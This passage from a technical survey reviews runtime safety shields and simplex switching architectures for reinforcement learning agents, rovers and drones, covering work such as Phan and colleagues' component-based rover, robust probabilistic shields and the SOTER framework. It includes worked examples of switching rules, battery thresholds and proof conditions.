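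The guarantee covers only the steps the shield looks ahead. An agent can pass every check and still arrive in a state where all its options are dangerous, because the last step need not end in a recoverable set. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The computation also has no firm time limit, so the agent needs a safe way to wait for the result.

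Online shielding differs from model predictive shielding, which switches to a separate safe policy when that policy might soon be unable to keep the agent safe. An online shield lets the agent choose among all the actions that are safe enough.

### Learning the model as well

Pranger and colleagues had proposed adaptive shields. Their method starts from a model that may be wrong, corrects it with data from the run, and periodically rebuilds the shield. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, by Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), starts with no model. Their program records what happens during training and builds an automaton that reproduces it. The program merges states that behave alike, so after a crash in one place, the shield can block the same mistake in a similar place the agent has not yet tried.

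Early in training, a standard version of this method merges too many states, because there is little evidence yet that any two of them differ. The shield would then block harmless actions and stop the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues merge two states only if a long enough sequence of matching events supports it. They also treat any action the agent has not tried as safe, because an agent limited to actions already known to be safe could never start. An ordinary shield is more cautious, because its abstraction must include every possible outcome.

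The shield therefore cannot prevent the first accident of a new kind. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, after the agent has explored every action the shield allows, in runs long enough to cover the whole system. The proof also assumes that the system always responds the same way to the same moves by the agent and the environment.

They compared the method with unshielded learning on seven tasks, including the water tank, and trained 30 controllers per task with each method. In a car-racing game, the shield cut the number of training runs with undesired behaviour by about 77%. On a small grid with another robot moving at random, the average number of such runs fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The finished controllers for that grid were also less safe, with 73% of test runs free of undesired behaviour, compared with 80% after unshielded training. The shield added up to two and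 a half hours to training. The method is therefore useful in a simulator or on sturdy equipment, but thousands of failures would be unacceptable on an expensive robot.

### Robust shields

Data can also provide a guarantee before training starts, if the shield accounts for uncertainty in the data. Suppose a robot crosses a tile 100 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs up to 3.6%. After 10,000 crossings without a slip, the upper end falls to about 0.04%.

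In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield from such intervals. The shield must keep the agent's risk over the whole run within a fixed limit, even if an opponent chooses the probabilities within the intervals. It does this by tracking a risk budget. Each action divides the remaining budget among the states it might lead to, and the average of these shares, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed that budget.

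Suppose the remaining risk budget is 5%, and an action leads either to a slippery corridor or to a dry one where the robot can avoid all risk. If each outcome has a probability of exactly one half, the shield can assign 10% to the slippery corridor and nothing to the dry one, for an average of 5%. If the data only narrow the probability of the slippery corridor to between 40% and 60%, the worst-case average would be 6%, so the shield can assign that corridor at most 8.3%. If the corridor's lowest achievable risk is higher than that, the shield blocks the action. Because the budget carries over from step to step, small risks cannot accumulate unnoticed, as they can when each action has its own limit.

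In the experiments, the learned intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. If they do, the chance of breaking the rule is guaranteed to stay below the chosen limit during both training and use. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, for the learned model, the shield permits every policy that is safe in this sense.

They compared these shields with ones built from simple estimates in variants of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the video game *Pac-Man*. The robust shields met the required level of safety, while the simple ones often missed it when data were limited. Each measurement used only 15 test runs, averaged over three repetitions, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the tests. When there were too few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit, but as samples increased, the agents' rewards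 approached those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities.

The method took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state from a simulator. The guarantee therefore applies to the simulator, and it holds for a robot only to the extent that the simulator matches it. Because data alone cannot show that an event never happens, the engineer also has to supply either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns agents that learn from recorded data, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines shielding with a learned decision process.

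### Easier tools

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute the limited use of shields partly to a lack of convenient software. Their existing program for computing shields, Tempest, produced a table that users had to connect to their own training code. The new version, TempestPy, is a library for Python, the language most reinforcement learning research uses. It adds a shield to a standard training script in a few lines of code. Users can have the shield either list the safe actions before each decision or correct unsafe choices afterwards, as in the 2017 work.

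The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the least dangerous ones, so violations can still occur even when the model is correct. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent slipped into the lava a few times during training, while an unshielded agent kept doing so throughout. In another test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. This time the shield allowed no risk and assumed that the opponent might make any move, and the agent reliably avoided capture.

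Users still have to write a model for any environment outside a family of simple grid worlds, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. For the grid worlds, Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the same description that defines the world, so the two match by construction. They acknowledge that their program stores every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for Isaac Lab, a library for training simulated robots.

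## Phan and colleagues: several switches in one robot (2017)

A robot's software usually consists of several controllers. One might choose destinations, another steer and a third turn the wheels. A switch that protects one controller may therefore depend on what the others do. A group based at Stony Brook University in New York studied this problem in simulations of the Quickbot, a small two-wheeled robot designed for an online robotics course. Their design includes a switch they had developed earlier that prevents collisions.

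### Obstacles in the blind spots

*Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses a few facts about the shapes of obstacles to make up for gaps in a robot's sensing. The simulated Quickbot has eight evenly spaced distance sensors, each covering 5° and reaching 0.8 m, with 40° blind spots between them. Sensors placed closer together would interfere with one another, a wide-angle laser scanner would cost thousands of dollars more, and repeatedly stopping to turn and look into the gaps would waste time and power.

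Their safe controller simply brakes as hard as it can. At each check, the decision module works through four steps:

1. Find every position the robot could reach before the next check.
2. Expand this region by the braking distance and, if obstacles can move, by the distance they could travel. The result is the safety region.
3. Use the sensor readings to find every nearby point where an obstacle could be.
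4. Switch to the safe controller if any of those points lies inside the safety region.

Engineers can carry out the first two steps in advance. If nothing limits how quickly the robot can turn or speed up, the safety region is a disc of radius vT + v²/(2b), where v is the top speed, T the decision period and b the braking deceleration. The simulated robot had a top speed of 0.715 m/s, a decision period of 0.1 s and a braking deceleration of 30 m/s², so the radius was 8 cm.

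Moving obstacles require a larger region, and its size depends on what the robot has to guarantee. The last two radii below are for obstacles that move at up to 0.715 m/s, react within 0.02 s and brake at 20 m/s². These values come from one of the researchers' examples.

| Guarantee | What engineers must know about obstacles' motion | Radius of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety: the robot hits no stationary obstacle | nothing | 8.0 cm |
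| Passive safety: the robot is at rest before any collision | top speed | 16.9 cm |
| Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves obstacles room to stop | top speed, reaction time and braking strength | 19.6 cm |

Passive safety is a weak guarantee, because the robot may stop in front of someone who cannot avoid it. Passive friendly safety prevents this, but only if the values assumed for the obstacles are correct. Human reaction times are roughly ten times the one used in the example. A reaction time of 0.2 s would increase the radius to 32 cm.

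The third step is difficult because a thin pole could stand unseen between two sensors. Phan and colleagues therefore assume that obstacles have flat sides, no corner sharper than a known angle and no edge shorter than a known length. They also assume that obstacles are far enough apart that neighbouring sensors never detect different obstacles at the same time. A corner can then extend only a limited distance into a blind spot before its sides cross the sensor beams.

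Suppose obstacles have long sides and no corner sharper than 70°, and two neighbouring sensors both read 30 cm. The tip of a corner between them could be as close as 9 cm, just outside the 8 cm disc, so the advanced controller stays in control. If both sensors read 26 cm, the tip could be inside the disc, and the robot stops. By the same geometry, the proof requires every obstacle edge to be at least about 26 cm long, which may suit a warehouse with pallets and shelving but excludes thin obstacles such as chair legs.

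In simulation, the researchers placed a 70° corner in two positions chosen to test the rule. Both times, the robot stopped just before the corner entered the disc, so the rule was not unnecessarily cautious. They also replaced the disc with a smaller polygon computed from the limits on how quickly the wheels can change speed. The robot then drove past an obstacle that had stopped it when it used the disc.

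The simulated brakes slowed the robot at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary wheels would skid long before that. Braking at 5 m/s² would increase the disc's radius from 8 to 12 cm. The proof also treats the robot as a point, although each wheel is about 5 cm from its centre. Phan and colleagues point to an existing method for including the robot's shape. They leave to future work a rule for returning control to the advanced controller, so a robot that had stopped would stay where it was.

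### One switch or several

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) studied a rover with three components. Mission planning chooses the next destination every 0.2 s, navigation sets the speed and turning rate every 0.1 s, and inner-loop control drives the wheels every 0.05 s. The rover has to visit a list of targets without hitting anything or running out of power. It has no map of obstacles or charging stations, and it can detect a station only from within 10 cm.

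A single switch around all this software would need a safe controller that could plan, navigate and drive. Engineers would also have to analyse the components together to decide when to switch, and the number of combined states grows very quickly as components are added. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) likewise says that monitors for such a switch are extremely difficult to design when the software consists of many communicating programs.

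A central decision module could instead choose a controller for each component. With n components, there would be 2ⁿ combinations of controllers, and engineers would have to compute a recoverable set for each combination. Three components would require 8 sets, and ten would require 1,024.

Giving each component an independent switch is simpler, but it does not keep the rover safe. Suppose the battery runs low and the mission-planning switch sends the rover back to a charging station. The navigation switch leaves its advanced controller in charge because no obstacle is nearby. That controller then takes a long detour, and the battery runs out on the way. Both switches worked as designed, but neither controlled the energy used on the return journey.

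### Assume-guarantee contracts

To connect the switches, Phan and colleagues gave each component an assume-guarantee contract, which lists the component's inputs and outputs, what it may assume about its surroundings, and what it must guarantee. In the general definition from *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024), a component fulfils its contract if the guarantee holds in every environment that satisfies the assumption. Schierman, a co-author of the rover paper, had already used such contracts for aircraft. The rover paper added a formal proof rule and switches that act together.

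The rule uses the notation ⟨p⟩ M [s] ⟨q⟩. This means that if p is true at the start of an update period, component M keeps q true until the end of that period, which lasts s clock ticks. The proof rule is:

If ⟨p⟩ M₁ [s₁] ⟨q⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ [s₂] ⟨p⟩, then ⟨true⟩ (M₁ ∥ M₂) [s₁] ⟨q⟩.

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together, and "true" means that no assumption is needed. If M₁ ensures q whenever p holds, and M₂ always ensures p, the combined system always ensures q. M₂ must not rely on M₁ in return, because that would make the argument circular.

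The rover's contracts form a chain:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | once it orders a return, the journey back will cost no more than a stated amount | the battery always holds enough energy to get back |
| Navigation | the rover's physical limits and abilities are as listed | no collisions, and a return journey within the stated amount once mission planning orders one |
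| Inner-loop control and the rover itself | nothing | the rover's physical limits and abilities are as listed |

Engineers can derive the mission-planning switch from its own contract, without analysing how navigation works. For the last row, Phan and colleagues assumed without proof that the rover has the listed abilities, which include stopping instantly. The rest of the proof depends on this assumption.

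### Coordinated switching

Navigation's guarantee about energy applies only when mission planning has switched to its safe controller, which sends the rover back to recharge. Until then, navigation may use any amount of energy as long as it avoids collisions. Once the guarantee applies, only navigation's own safe controller can meet it, so navigation must switch at the same time.

Phan and colleagues use the term coordinated switching for cases where one component's move to its safe controller forces another component to do the same. In the rover, the mission-planning decision module triggers the navigation switch with a direct signal. Desai and colleagues, whose SOTER framework also combines several protected components, described coordinated switching as a complication and left it to future work.

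Navigation's safe controller takes the rover back along the path it came by. Without a map, this is the most realistic way to be sure of reaching a station, because a closer one might be behind an unknown obstacle. A recorder stores the rover's position and heading at every navigation step, and the researchers considered three ways of using such records:

- Replaying the recorded commands with the turns reversed works perfectly if nothing goes wrong, but small errors accumulate.
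- Turning on the spot towards each recorded position and driving straight to it corrects errors. However, it is slow, uses more energy and replaces curves with straight lines that might cross an obstacle.
- Calculating the speed and turning rate that bring the rover closest to the next recorded position and heading keeps errors small without the extra turns.

They chose the last of these. The earlier collision switch is part of the advanced controller for navigation, so it does not protect the rover on the way back. The proof instead relies on the rover having already driven that path without hitting anything.

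### The battery rule

Let B be the battery level, with 100 as a full charge, and let FE be the energy the rover has used since it last passed an accessible station. Mission planning orders a return when

B ≤ E_MP + E_180 + BE_MP + (1 + ε)FE.

E_MP is the most energy the rover could use before the next check, and BE_MP is the most it could need to retrace that stretch. Both are 2.032. E_180, the energy needed to turn round, is 1.524. The last term covers the rest of the journey back, and ε allows for it to take more energy than the journey out. The simulation had no errors, so the researchers set ε to 0, and the rule became B ≤ FE + 5.588.

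The proof uses the same induction as Bak and colleagues' switching test, showing that a rover that passes one check will still have enough energy at the next check to get back. It has four cases, one for each combination of controllers in charge before and after a check. It also covers switching back to the advanced controller, which is allowed only when B is above the threshold again.

In the published run, the rover passed a station, visited its first target and was heading for the second when the rule sent it back with B = 29.07. It reached the station with 0.07 left, so the return used 29.00. The turn took 1.524 of that and the drive took 27.476. With ε = 0, the drive out had also used 27.476, so the threshold was 27.476 + 5.588 = 33.06 when the rover turned back.

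The battery was already about four units below the threshold because the rover checks only every 0.2 s. Each unit of energy the rover uses on the way out lowers B by one and raises the threshold by one, so B falls by two relative to the threshold. The previous check let the rover continue, so the rover must have used more than 1.997 units in the 0.2 s after that check. The most it could have used in that time was 2.032 units, and the table assumes 2.00.

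| Moment | Battery level | Energy used since the station | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last check before the switch | 31.07 | 25.48 | 31.06 |
| Next check, rover turns back | 29.07 | 27.48 | 33.06 |
| After turning round | 27.55 | – | – |
| Arrival at the station | 0.07 | – | – |

The rule sets aside 4.064 units for driving the last stretch out and back, and the rover arrives with whatever is left of this. If the assumptions hold, that is always more than 0 and at most 4.064 units. Under the researchers' power model, driving straight at top speed uses only about 1.48 units in 0.2 s, which would have left at least 1.1 units on arrival. The rover must have been turning sharply just before the switch, since sharp turns use more power. Phan and colleagues take the 0.07 units left on arrival as a sign that the rule is tight, which is true when the rover is using energy at nearly its maximum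 rate.

Small errors would use up such a thin margin. If wheel slip had increased the energy needed for the drive back by 1%, or 0.27 units, the rover would have stopped short of the station. Setting ε to 0.05 would cover this and only slightly reduce the energy available for the trip out. A rover leaving a station with a full charge could use 46.1 units before reaching the threshold, compared with 47.2 when ε is 0.

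### Adding a mission deadline

The rover could satisfy both safety rules and still never finish its mission. Phan and colleagues therefore designed a second version that must visit every target within a fixed time, a requirement they call a bounded liveness property. Like the twenty-minute charger rule, it has a deadline, so a decision module can check whether the rover is about to run out of time.

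This version has a map of the targets and obstacles. Mission planning's advanced controller may add stops between targets, for instance to find a better route, while its safe controller sends the rover directly from one target to the next. Navigation's safe controller plans a path on the map and uses only two movements, turning on the spot and driving straight at a constant speed. This makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the travel time between any two points.

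At each check, the decision module finds every position the rover could reach before the next one. For each position, it calculates how long the safe controllers could take to visit the remaining targets. The advanced controllers stay in charge only if

longest completion time < time remaining − decision period.

Suppose 60 s remain, the decision period is 0.2 s and the longest completion time is 59.5 s. The rover may carry on, because 59.8 s will remain at the next check. At that check, the longest completion time from the positions the rover can now reach has risen to 59.7 s, but only 59.6 s would remain one period later. Mission planning and navigation therefore both switch to their safe controllers, which need at most 59.5 s of the 59.8 s left.

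Unlike Schneider's monitors, which can only halt a program, this design can enforce a real-time deadline, because the safe controllers can finish the mission if they had enough time to do so at the start. Phan and colleagues outline the proof but do not simulate this version.

The deadline and battery rules are not yet compatible, because the deadline version needs a map and assumes that the battery will last, while the battery version has no map and may send the rover back to a station at any time. A rover that had to obey both would need a time limit that included charging. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers some of these requirements together by checking whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle complete its checkpoints within its remaining budget while keeping out of restricted areas.

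### From the simulated rover to a real one

The rover study assumes that the rover can stop and change speed instantly. The journal paper on collisions, also from 2017, had already dropped this assumption, but the rover study reused the collision switch from a 2015 version that still made it. At the acceleration given in the journal paper, a robot would need about half a second, or five navigation steps, to reach the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s. A real rover therefore could not exactly reproduce abrupt changes of speed on the way back.

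A moved obstacle could break both safety guarantees. If someone puts a box on the path behind the rover, the rover may drive into it on the way back, because the collision switch is no longer active then. Adding a collision switch to the return journey would let the rover stop in time, but the rover might then lack the energy to find another way round.

The proof also depends on accurate readings. A battery gauge that read 0.1 too high would have stranded the rover in the published run. Increasing ε would not reliably cover this error, because ε multiplies the energy used since the last station and so adds almost nothing just after the rover leaves one. Engineers would need to add a separate allowance for gauge error.

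Phan and colleagues built these assumptions into the simulation, so it could not test them. It shows that the rule and the coordinated switch work together in one example, but not that a physical rover would get back to its station. They planned to add errors in sensing and movement later.

Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, tested a battery guarantee on a physical rover. As the rover explores, a path planner keeps providing a route to the charging station, so the rover need not retrace its outward path. A filter places a reference point on this route according to how much energy remains and makes the rover follow that point. The method assumes that obstacles do not move.

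The eware filter for drones, described in *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025), considers flight paths that follow part of the mission and then return to the charger. It lets the drone continue only if the drone has enough energy. A version for several drones also spaces out their visits so they can share one charger.

### Teams of robots

Several members of the Stony Brook group later found a case in which switches need no coordination. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) gave each robot in a team its own switch, so some robots can use their advanced controllers while others use their safe ones.

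This works because the safe controllers divide the responsibility for each rule in advance. For example, if two robots may approach each other at no more than 1 m/s in total, each safe controller limits its own robot's speed towards the other to 0.5 m/s. Together they obey the rule without exchanging messages. The limit is sometimes stricter than necessary, since a robot has to keep to 0.5 m/s even when the other is moving away. If a robot is using its advanced controller, its decision module applies the usual worst-case test to the actions of both robots.

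Mehmood and colleagues also added a rule for returning control, which the 2017 collision switch lacked. A robot goes back to its advanced controller only when the switching rule is certain not to apply for several more steps, which prevents rapid switching. They proved that the whole team stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every robot uses the method. The proof assumes that all the robots are of the same type and run their checks at the same time, though the researchers say they could relax the timing assumption. In their flocking example, each robot must also measure its neighbours' positions and speeds accurately.

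## SOTER: runtime assurance as a programming language (2018 to 2020)

Phan and colleagues worked out each of their rover's switches between controllers by hand, based on what that rover could do. SOTER lets a programmer declare the same arrangement in a few lines by naming an advanced controller, a safe controller and some facts about the pair. The compiler then generates the decision module. Desai and colleagues proved that a module that meets a short list of conditions stays safe, even when it hands control back to the advanced controller. They credit the rover's component-based design to Schierman, a co-author of the rover paper, although Phan is its first author.

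### DRONA

*DRONA* (Desai, Saha and colleagues, 2017) presented SOTER's forerunner, a framework for programming teams of robots. The main example was a fleet of drones delivering mail. Each robot collects all the others' planned routes before planning its own, so that no two robots are in the same part of the map at the same time.

The robots' clocks never agree exactly, so a robot may be slightly ahead of or behind its announced route. If two clocks can differ by up to β and each step of a route lasts τ, two robots can be out of sync by at most β/τ steps, rounded up. The planner therefore keeps each robot out of any place that another might occupy up to that many steps earlier or later. Planning one route for a team of 128 robots on a 256 × 256 grid took about half a second.

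DRONA programs consist of state machines that send each other messages. Programmers write them in P, a language that Microsoft first used for the USB 3.0 drivers in Windows 8.1, according to *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* by Desai, Qadeer and Seshia. A model checker can run such a program through the many orders in which its messages might arrive. In the mail system, the model checker took a few seconds to find a bug that made a robot plan around another robot's old route, which could cause a collision. Two hours of random simulation had not reproduced the bug.

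These checks assume that the manufacturer's control software works and that every robot follows its route. Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017), in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, began to check that assumption in flight. They defined a tube around each leg of a drone's route and used more than 1,000 recorded trajectories to predict how wide the tube should be and how long the leg should take. Two of 50 trajectories round a figure of eight broke these limits. A monitor could warn that the drone was drifting towards the edge of its tube, but there was no proved fallback to respond to the warning until SOTER added one.

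### Declaring a module

A SOTER program is a collection of nodes, which are processes that run at fixed intervals and exchange messages through named channels called topics, much as in ROS. For example, one node in the drone's software subscribes to the topics that carry the drone's position and next waypoint. Every 10 ms it reads the latest values, calculates a command and publishes it on another topic.

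To protect this node, the programmer declares a module with five parts:

- the advanced controller, here the node just described
- the safe controller
- the decision period
- a test of whether the plant could leave the safe set within two decision periods
- a test of whether the plant is in a smaller "safer" set, where the advanced controller may take over again

In Desai and colleagues' example, the advanced controller runs every 10 ms, the safe controller every 60 ms, and the decision module every 150 ms.

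The compiler generates the decision module and translates the program into C. Both controllers keep running, but the decision module allows only one at a time to publish its commands. Every module starts with the safe controller in charge. The compiler also produces a version of the program for a testing tool, which works through the orders in which the nodes could run and uses simplified models of components not written in SOTER.

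The decision module that SOTER generates to automate the switching is very short, because the programmer has to supply the two tests, which contain all the physics. Engineers still have to calculate where the boundaries lie, which Desai and colleagues did with existing reachability tools.

### Switching in both directions

At each check, the decision module applies three rules:

1. If the safe controller is in charge and the plant is in the safer set, the advanced controller takes over.
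2. If the advanced controller is in charge and any commands could take the plant out of the safe set within two periods, the safe controller takes over.
3. Otherwise, nothing changes.

Many earlier designs had only the second rule. Phan and colleagues' rover could also return control, but they had proved its rule for doing so only for the battery.

The drone from the braking example, which accelerates and brakes at up to 5 m/s² and has a decision period of 0.1 s, can illustrate the rules. If the safe set is the recoverable set, which contains the states from which full braking would stop the drone before the wall, the second rule requires a switch when the distance to the wall is less than v²/10 + 0.4v + 0.2 metres, where v is the speed in m/s. The safer set in this example contains every state beyond that distance, which is how Desai and colleagues chose it in their experiments.

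| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Switching distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.1 m | 5.0 m/s | 4.7 m | advanced controller stays in charge |
| 0.1 s | 4.6 m | 5.0 m/s | 4.7 m | safe controller takes over |
| 0.2 s | 4.125 m | 4.5 m/s | 4.025 m | advanced controller takes over again |
| 0.3 s | 3.65 m | 5.0 m/s | 4.7 m | safe controller takes over |
| 0.4 s | 3.125 m | 5.5 m/s | 5.425 m | safe controller stays in charge |

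The first time the safe controller takes over, it brakes immediately, and a tenth of a second later the drone has slowed enough for the advanced controller to resume. That controller accelerates as hard as it can, so at 0.3 s the decision module switches back to the safe controller. This time the safe controller isn't due to run until 0.4 s, and until then the motors keep following the last command, which was full acceleration. When the drone starts to brake, it is 3.125 m from the wall and needs 3.025 m to stop, so it stops 10 cm from the wall.

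The second period of look-ahead allows for this delay. If the module looked only one period ahead, the switching distance at 5 m/s would be 3.55 m, and the advanced controller would still be in control after the check at 0.3 s. The module would switch at 0.4 s, and if the drone did not brake until 0.5 s, it would hit the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

If the safe controller runs more often than the decision module, looking two full periods ahead is further than necessary. In Desai and colleagues' example, a lookahead of 150 + 60 = 210 ms would be enough. Their rule uses 300 ms, so it takes control away from the advanced controller sooner.

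### The conditions and the proof

Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1a | Both controllers run at least once in every decision period. |
| P1b | Both controllers publish on the same topics. |
| P2a | From any state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the plant in the safe set forever. |
| P2b | From any state in the safe set, the safe controller eventually brings the plant into the safer set and keeps it there for at least one period. |
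| P3 | From any state in the safer set, no commands can take the plant out of the safe set within two periods. |

As with earlier switches, engineers need to know only the full range of commands the advanced controller could issue, not how it works.

The theorem is that a well-formed module that starts correctly always meets one of two conditions. Either the safe controller is in charge and the plant is in the safe set, or the advanced controller is in charge and no commands could take the plant out of the safe set within one period. The proof shows that this remains true from each check to the next. Its four cases all appear in the table above.

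**The advanced controller stays in control (0 s).** The check has just shown that the plant cannot leave the safe set within two periods. The next check comes after one period, so at least one more period will remain before the plant could leave the safe set.

**The safe controller takes over (0.1 s and 0.3 s).** Just before the check, the advanced controller was in control and the plant could not leave the safe set within one period. The safe controller runs within that period (P1a) and keeps the plant safe from then on (P2a).

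**The advanced controller takes over again (0.2 s).** The plant is in the safer set, so by P3 it cannot leave the safe set within two periods, and the decision module checks again after one period.

**The safe controller stays in charge (0.4 s).** P2a covers this case directly.

The safety proof doesn't use P2b, which ensures that the advanced controller eventually gets control back. The drone in the table fails this condition because its safe controller can only brake. It leaves the drone hovering 10 cm from the wall, but a drone at rest must be at least 20 cm away before the advanced controller may resume. The drone is safe but stays there indefinitely. To satisfy P2b, the safe controller must also move the drone away from the wall.

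P3 ensures that the advanced controller keeps control for at least one period after it resumes. Control can still switch at every check, as it does between 0.1 s and 0.3 s. A smaller safer set would reduce the switching but keep the slower controller in charge for longer. In SOTER, the programmer chooses the set. Mehmood and colleagues' later rule for teams of robots returns control more cautiously.

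### Momentum and the safe set

P2a holds in the braking example because the safe set takes speed into account. For their own drone, Desai and colleagues describe the safe set as the region that no obstacle occupies. Taken literally, that definition makes P2a false for any drone with momentum. A drone 1 m from a wall, flying towards it at 5 m/s, is in free space, but no controller can keep it there.

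The switching rule would fail as well. From 5 m/s, the example drone can cover at most 1.1 m in two periods, so the module would leave the advanced controller in charge until the wall was 1.1 m away. Even if the drone then braked immediately, it would hit the wall at about 3.7 m/s.

A larger boundary around each obstacle would make a crash less likely, but the condition would still fail because a fast drone at the boundary would cross it.

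Desai and colleagues may have accounted for speed in their actual calculations. They generated the safe controller with a tool called FaSTrack and computed the switching boundary with a Hamilton-Jacobi reachability toolbox, and both can handle models that include velocity. The theorem is correct either way, but it is unclear whether the drone, as they describe it, satisfies the theorem's conditions.

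### The battery and planner modules

Desai and colleagues built two more modules for the same drone, which patrols a simulated city. One makes sure that it lands before its battery runs out. The advanced controller simply passes on the planned route, and the safe controller replaces it with a plan for landing. The decision module switches when

b − cost* < T_max,

where b is the battery charge, cost* is the most the drone could use in two decision periods, and T_max is the charge needed to land from the greatest height it can reach. If landing takes at most 10% of a full charge and cost* is 2%, the drone starts to land when its charge falls below 12%.

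SOTER defines the safe set for this module as every state with some charge left, which raises the same problem as before. A drone high above the ground with 1% left is in that set but cannot land. The general rule, applied literally, would not trigger a landing until the charge fell to about 2%. SOTER's actual rule for this module avoids the problem by including T_max, which keeps enough charge in reserve to land.

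The advanced controller resumes only when the charge is above 85%. The wide gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. But landing does not recharge a battery, so this module satisfies P2b only if somebody charges the drone or it lands on a charger.

The other module protects the route planner, which came from a third-party library. Desai and colleagues planted bugs in the planner so that some of its routes ran through obstacles, then wrapped it in a module whose rule forbade such routes. The drone's momentum does not matter for this rule, which applies to the planned route and not to the drone's motion along it.

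### Test results

Desai and colleagues measured how much SOTER slowed the drone on the four-waypoint course where the PX4 autopilot's own controller had overshot into obstacles. The trip took 10 s on average with that controller alone, 14 s with SOTER and 24 s with the safe controller alone.

The drone then visited randomly chosen points in the simulated city for 104 hours, covering about 1,505 km. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. In 109 cases, called disengagements, a safe controller took over and averted a possible failure. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

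They report that in every crash, the decision module had ordered the switch but the safe controller did not run in time. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every node runs on schedule and that its code takes no time to execute. The test system relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which guarantee neither. In the table's example, a delay of 0.1 s would be enough to cause a crash. If the safe controller had run at 0.5 s instead of 0.4 s, the drone would have been 2.55 m from the wall, moving at 6 m/s, and would have needed 3.6 m to stop.

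Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work. Bak and colleagues had already put the safe controller on its own chip to protect it from this kind of failure. About a quarter of the emergency switches came too late if the crashes are separate from the 109 disengagements, and nearly a third did if the 109 include them. The tests had no matching run without SOTER, so it is unclear how many crashes it prevented.

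The team also flew a real drone, a 3DR Iris. The project's website, Drona, describes several demonstrations. In one, the advanced controller explored a space without knowing where the walls were. When the drone got too close to a wall, the safe controller took it back to the middle, and the advanced controller resumed exploring. In another, the drone visited numbered cards, and the team treated its battery as empty after three visits. The drone always returned to the charging point before a fourth visit, and sometimes earlier than it had to. These demonstrations show that the switching works in both directions, but they don't measure how often it would fail.

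In the case study, Desai and colleagues also assumed that all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, that there was no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its position was accurate within known limits. These assumptions may not hold outdoors. A strong gust could push the drone out of the reachable set that the decision module had computed, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Combining modules

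A second theorem covers a robot with several modules. If every module is well-formed and no two publish on the same topic, all their safety rules hold at once. The proof is short because each module has to meet its conditions whatever the rest of the software does, so adding other modules cannot break its safety rule.

This makes modules easy to combine, but it also prevents them from relying on one another's guarantees, which Phan and colleagues' contracts allow. The battery module needs such a guarantee because its safe controller only publishes a landing plan, which the steering module has to carry out. If the steering module's advanced controller flies a long detour first, the battery may run out, as it could on a rover whose switches work independently. The battery module alone cannot guarantee a landing, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover it.

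Coordinated switching would solve this by making the steering module use its own safe controller whenever the battery module triggers a landing, but SOTER had no way to declare such a connection.

### The version for ROS

*SOTER on ROS* (2020) rebuilt the framework so that programmers could use it with different kinds of robots. The switching logic is written in P, the language used for DRONA, while the controllers and monitors are separate C++ functions that programmers can replace without changing the rest. The compiled program runs on ROS.

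The decision module in this version checks the next few waypoints on the planned route instead of computing a reachable set. If any of those waypoints is in a dangerous place, the safe controller takes over. In one simulation, a drone explored a square area using a planner without information about the surrounding walls. The drone kept farther from the walls when the decision module looked two waypoints ahead instead of one.

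This check is almost instantaneous but provides less protection. The original rule accounted for any command the advanced controller might issue, whereas this one assumes that the robot will follow its plan. Every waypoint can pass the check even if the drone overshoots one and hits a wall, as it did under the PX4 controller. The 2018 proof therefore does not apply to these monitors.

A second simulation had two small wheeled robots making deliveries, each with three monitors:

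| Monitor | What the safe controller does |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | one robot waits until the other has reached its destination |
| Geofence (a boundary the robot must not cross) | the robot abandons its current plan and goes on to the next destination |
| Battery | the robot returns to its charging station |

All three monitors act on the component that carries out the plan, so the second theorem, which requires separate outputs, does not apply. The programmers instead ranked the monitors in the order shown, and if several raise an alarm together, the robot follows the highest-ranked one. The ranking determines which safe controller runs, but it does not ensure that the other rules hold. For example, a robot with a low battery that has to wait for the other robot might no longer have enough charge to reach its station. *SOTER on ROS* describes combining the monitors' decisions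 as a manual step and leaves a systematic method to future work.

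## Neural controllers and unverified fallbacks (2019 to 2026)

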